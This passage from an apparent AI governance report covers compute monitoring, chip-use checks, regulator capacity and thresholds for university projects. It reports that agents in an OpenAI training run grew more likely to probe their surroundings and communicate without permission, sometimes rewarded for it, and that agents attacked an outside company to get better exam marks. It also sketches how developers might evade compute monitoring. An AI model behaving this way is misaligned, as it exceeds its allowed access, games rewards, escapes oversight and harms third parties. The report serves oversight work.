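Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to maintain a public database of large data centres. Like electricity records, it shows how much computing a site can do, but not whether its chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Outside estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity are uncertain by more than the size of a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The company run would use 100,000 such chips, which is less than 6% of the central estimate and less than a ninth of the width of the range. OpenAI could have started or finished a run of that size without giving outsiders reason to change their estimates.

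Cloud providers know more and, like a supercomputing centre, can use their records to calculate an upper limit on a customer's FLOP. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The US proposals on cloud reporting covered only foreign customers. A similar duty for very large domestic customers would give officials an independent check on these two leading developers, but not on a developer that owns its data centres, as in the company run. The duty would also have to cover the provider's affiliates, since Google DeepMind uses chips that belong to its parent company.

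Spreading a run over several sites makes these records harder to interpret. If a developer links large data centres from different providers, every site remains visible, but no provider sees the whole run. The agency could add up the records by developer instead of by building.

A developer trying to avoid regulation altogether might spread its training run across many small sites that nobody has to register. Rahman finds that this is becoming more feasible but gets much more expensive as the run grows. He recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, checking financial records and limiting both the memory and the speed of unregistered clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, but warns that this would make tracking chips more difficult and intrusive. A low enough threshold would cover equipment that ordinary laboratories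 and small businesses own. For now, inspectors would do better to focus on the known frontier developers than to search for hidden ones.

Inspectors might eventually be able to use technical checks to detect whether registered chips are in use. Belfield describes a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic challenge, a calculation that an idle chip can complete promptly. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The inspector can't see what the chip is computing, which protects the company's secrets but also makes it impossible to distinguish a dangerous run from a harmless one by this method.

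*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that auditors verify the figures. Anthropic has suggested publishing a similar breakdown. Lifland mainly argues that a developer can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, so an auditor has to account for all the chips first. This is persuasive for limits on the amount of research. A rule about protecting model weights depends less on accounting for every chip, because an inspector can check the weights' security directly.

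No existing law requires either method. An agency could start by comparing a company's job logs with its electricity bills and chip purchases. If a large share of the chips had no recorded work but the power bill was normal, the inspector would have reason to ask what those chips were doing.

### Judging a model halfway through

An inspector who reaches the right run still has to decide whether it is dangerous. Training loss helps forecast a model's general capability, but it doesn't specifically indicate whether the model will deceive people or attack computers. Two other kinds of evidence are more useful, although neither is reliable enough to justify stopping a run automatically.

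The first gap concerns the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the internal model. It found that agents had become more likely during the run to probe their surroundings improperly and to communicate without permission. In some cases training had rewarded the misbehaviour. An inspector with access to those figures in June might have asked OpenAI to stop the run or change the rewards.

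However, OpenAI found the pattern with monitoring tools it had improved after learning what to look for. The finding also comes from a run that ended badly. To judge how useful the warning sign is, officials would need to know how often the same rise appears in runs that cause no trouble.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 30 large runs take place in a year and one of them is producing a dangerous model. A warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous runs and 10% of harmless ones. On average, officials would get 0.9 true alarms and 2.9 false ones:

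0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 2.9) ≈ 24%

Only about one alarm in four would be real. If officials paused a run as large as the company's for two weeks at each alarm, the idle chips would cost about $255 million a year. This could be worth paying to avoid a disaster, but it would be cheaper to inspect the run more closely after an alarm while it continues, and to pause it only if the inspection confirms the problem.

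The second kind of evidence comes from testing a checkpoint's abilities. According to OpenAI, tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. OpenAI says the break-in implies that this ability carries over to real systems. The tests were therefore a fair guide to the models' abilities, but they did not predict that agents would attack an outside company to get better marks in an exam.

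Ability tests also carry risks. The July attack happened during a test for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. A government that required such a test at every checkpoint would increase the activity that caused the accident. It should first check that the test environment is secure, which is a more familiar engineering question than whether a model is safe.

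With a safety case written before the run, the inspector could compare the results with the developer's own plan for testing and stopping instead of forming an opinion from scratch during the run. Someone would still have to decide whether the plan was adequate.

### The people who would do the work

Very few officials can judge such a plan. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The growth rates in the 2025 forecast imply that about 77 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two for each member of the unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

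The American and British institutes also started with little money compared with the companies they test. The British government gave its institute's forerunner an initial £100 million in 2023, and Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $137 million a day, enough to use up the British sum in less than a day and the American one in less than two hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because examining a model costs much less than training it and both institutes' figures are a few years old. But testing a model with a lot of thinking time also requires a lot of computing power.

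Money doesn't guarantee access. The British institute, probably the most experienced government tester in the world, lost access to Anthropic's models in June because of an American export order. After the break-in, OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR. They worked on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They learned a great deal, but they were there by invitation, and METR thinks a full investigation needs much more time.

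Governments could reduce their work by making companies produce most of the evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as one in which developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. A small office can check a sample of claims more easily than it can write a safety standard for every kind of model. Private auditors could add to the workforce, but they won't help much without good tests to run, and Krywko (2026) warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

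Government offices most need a steady income and a legal right of access. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of its new office. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would raise $50 million, five times what Congress first set aside for the American institute. The right of access should cover unreleased models and their training records, because a tester who saw only finished products would have missed the model behind the July attack.

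### The threshold problem for universities

A threshold high enough to exempt small projects also exempts universities entirely. None of the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 came from a university, and only two were above 10^26 FLOP. Belfield expects frontier runs to cost more than any academic group can raise. A threshold that covered the university run would have to be below 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the number of models covered rises quickly as the threshold falls. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP.

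| Threshold | Models above it | University run covered? | Chip cost of the smallest covered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 by mid-2025, 24 forecast by the end of 2026 | No | $139 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, about 77 forecast by the end of 2026 | No | $14 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 by May 2025 | Yes | $140,000 |

The costs assume the same chips, utilisation and price of $2 per chip-hour as in the company run. At the lowest threshold, a run costs about a third of the average grant that Stanford's ethics panel had reviewed, so many ordinary research projects could fall within the rule. If one examiner spent two weeks on each of the 324 models, the work would take about twelve and a half years, almost all of it spent on models weaker than ones people can already download.

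The low threshold would also miss some projects that deserve attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. If a second university fine-tuned the finished model on pathogen data with 1% of the original compute, it would use 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below even the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models, though the project might be more dangerous than the original run.

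This is another reason to base university reviews on a project's likely hazard instead of its compute. Before using a public supercomputer or a grant, the lead researcher could state whether the project will use pathogen data, which existing model it builds on, and whether the team expects the resulting model to outperform public models on a short list of dangerous tasks. Most teams could answer in an hour, and only those that answered yes to the first or last question would need a review.
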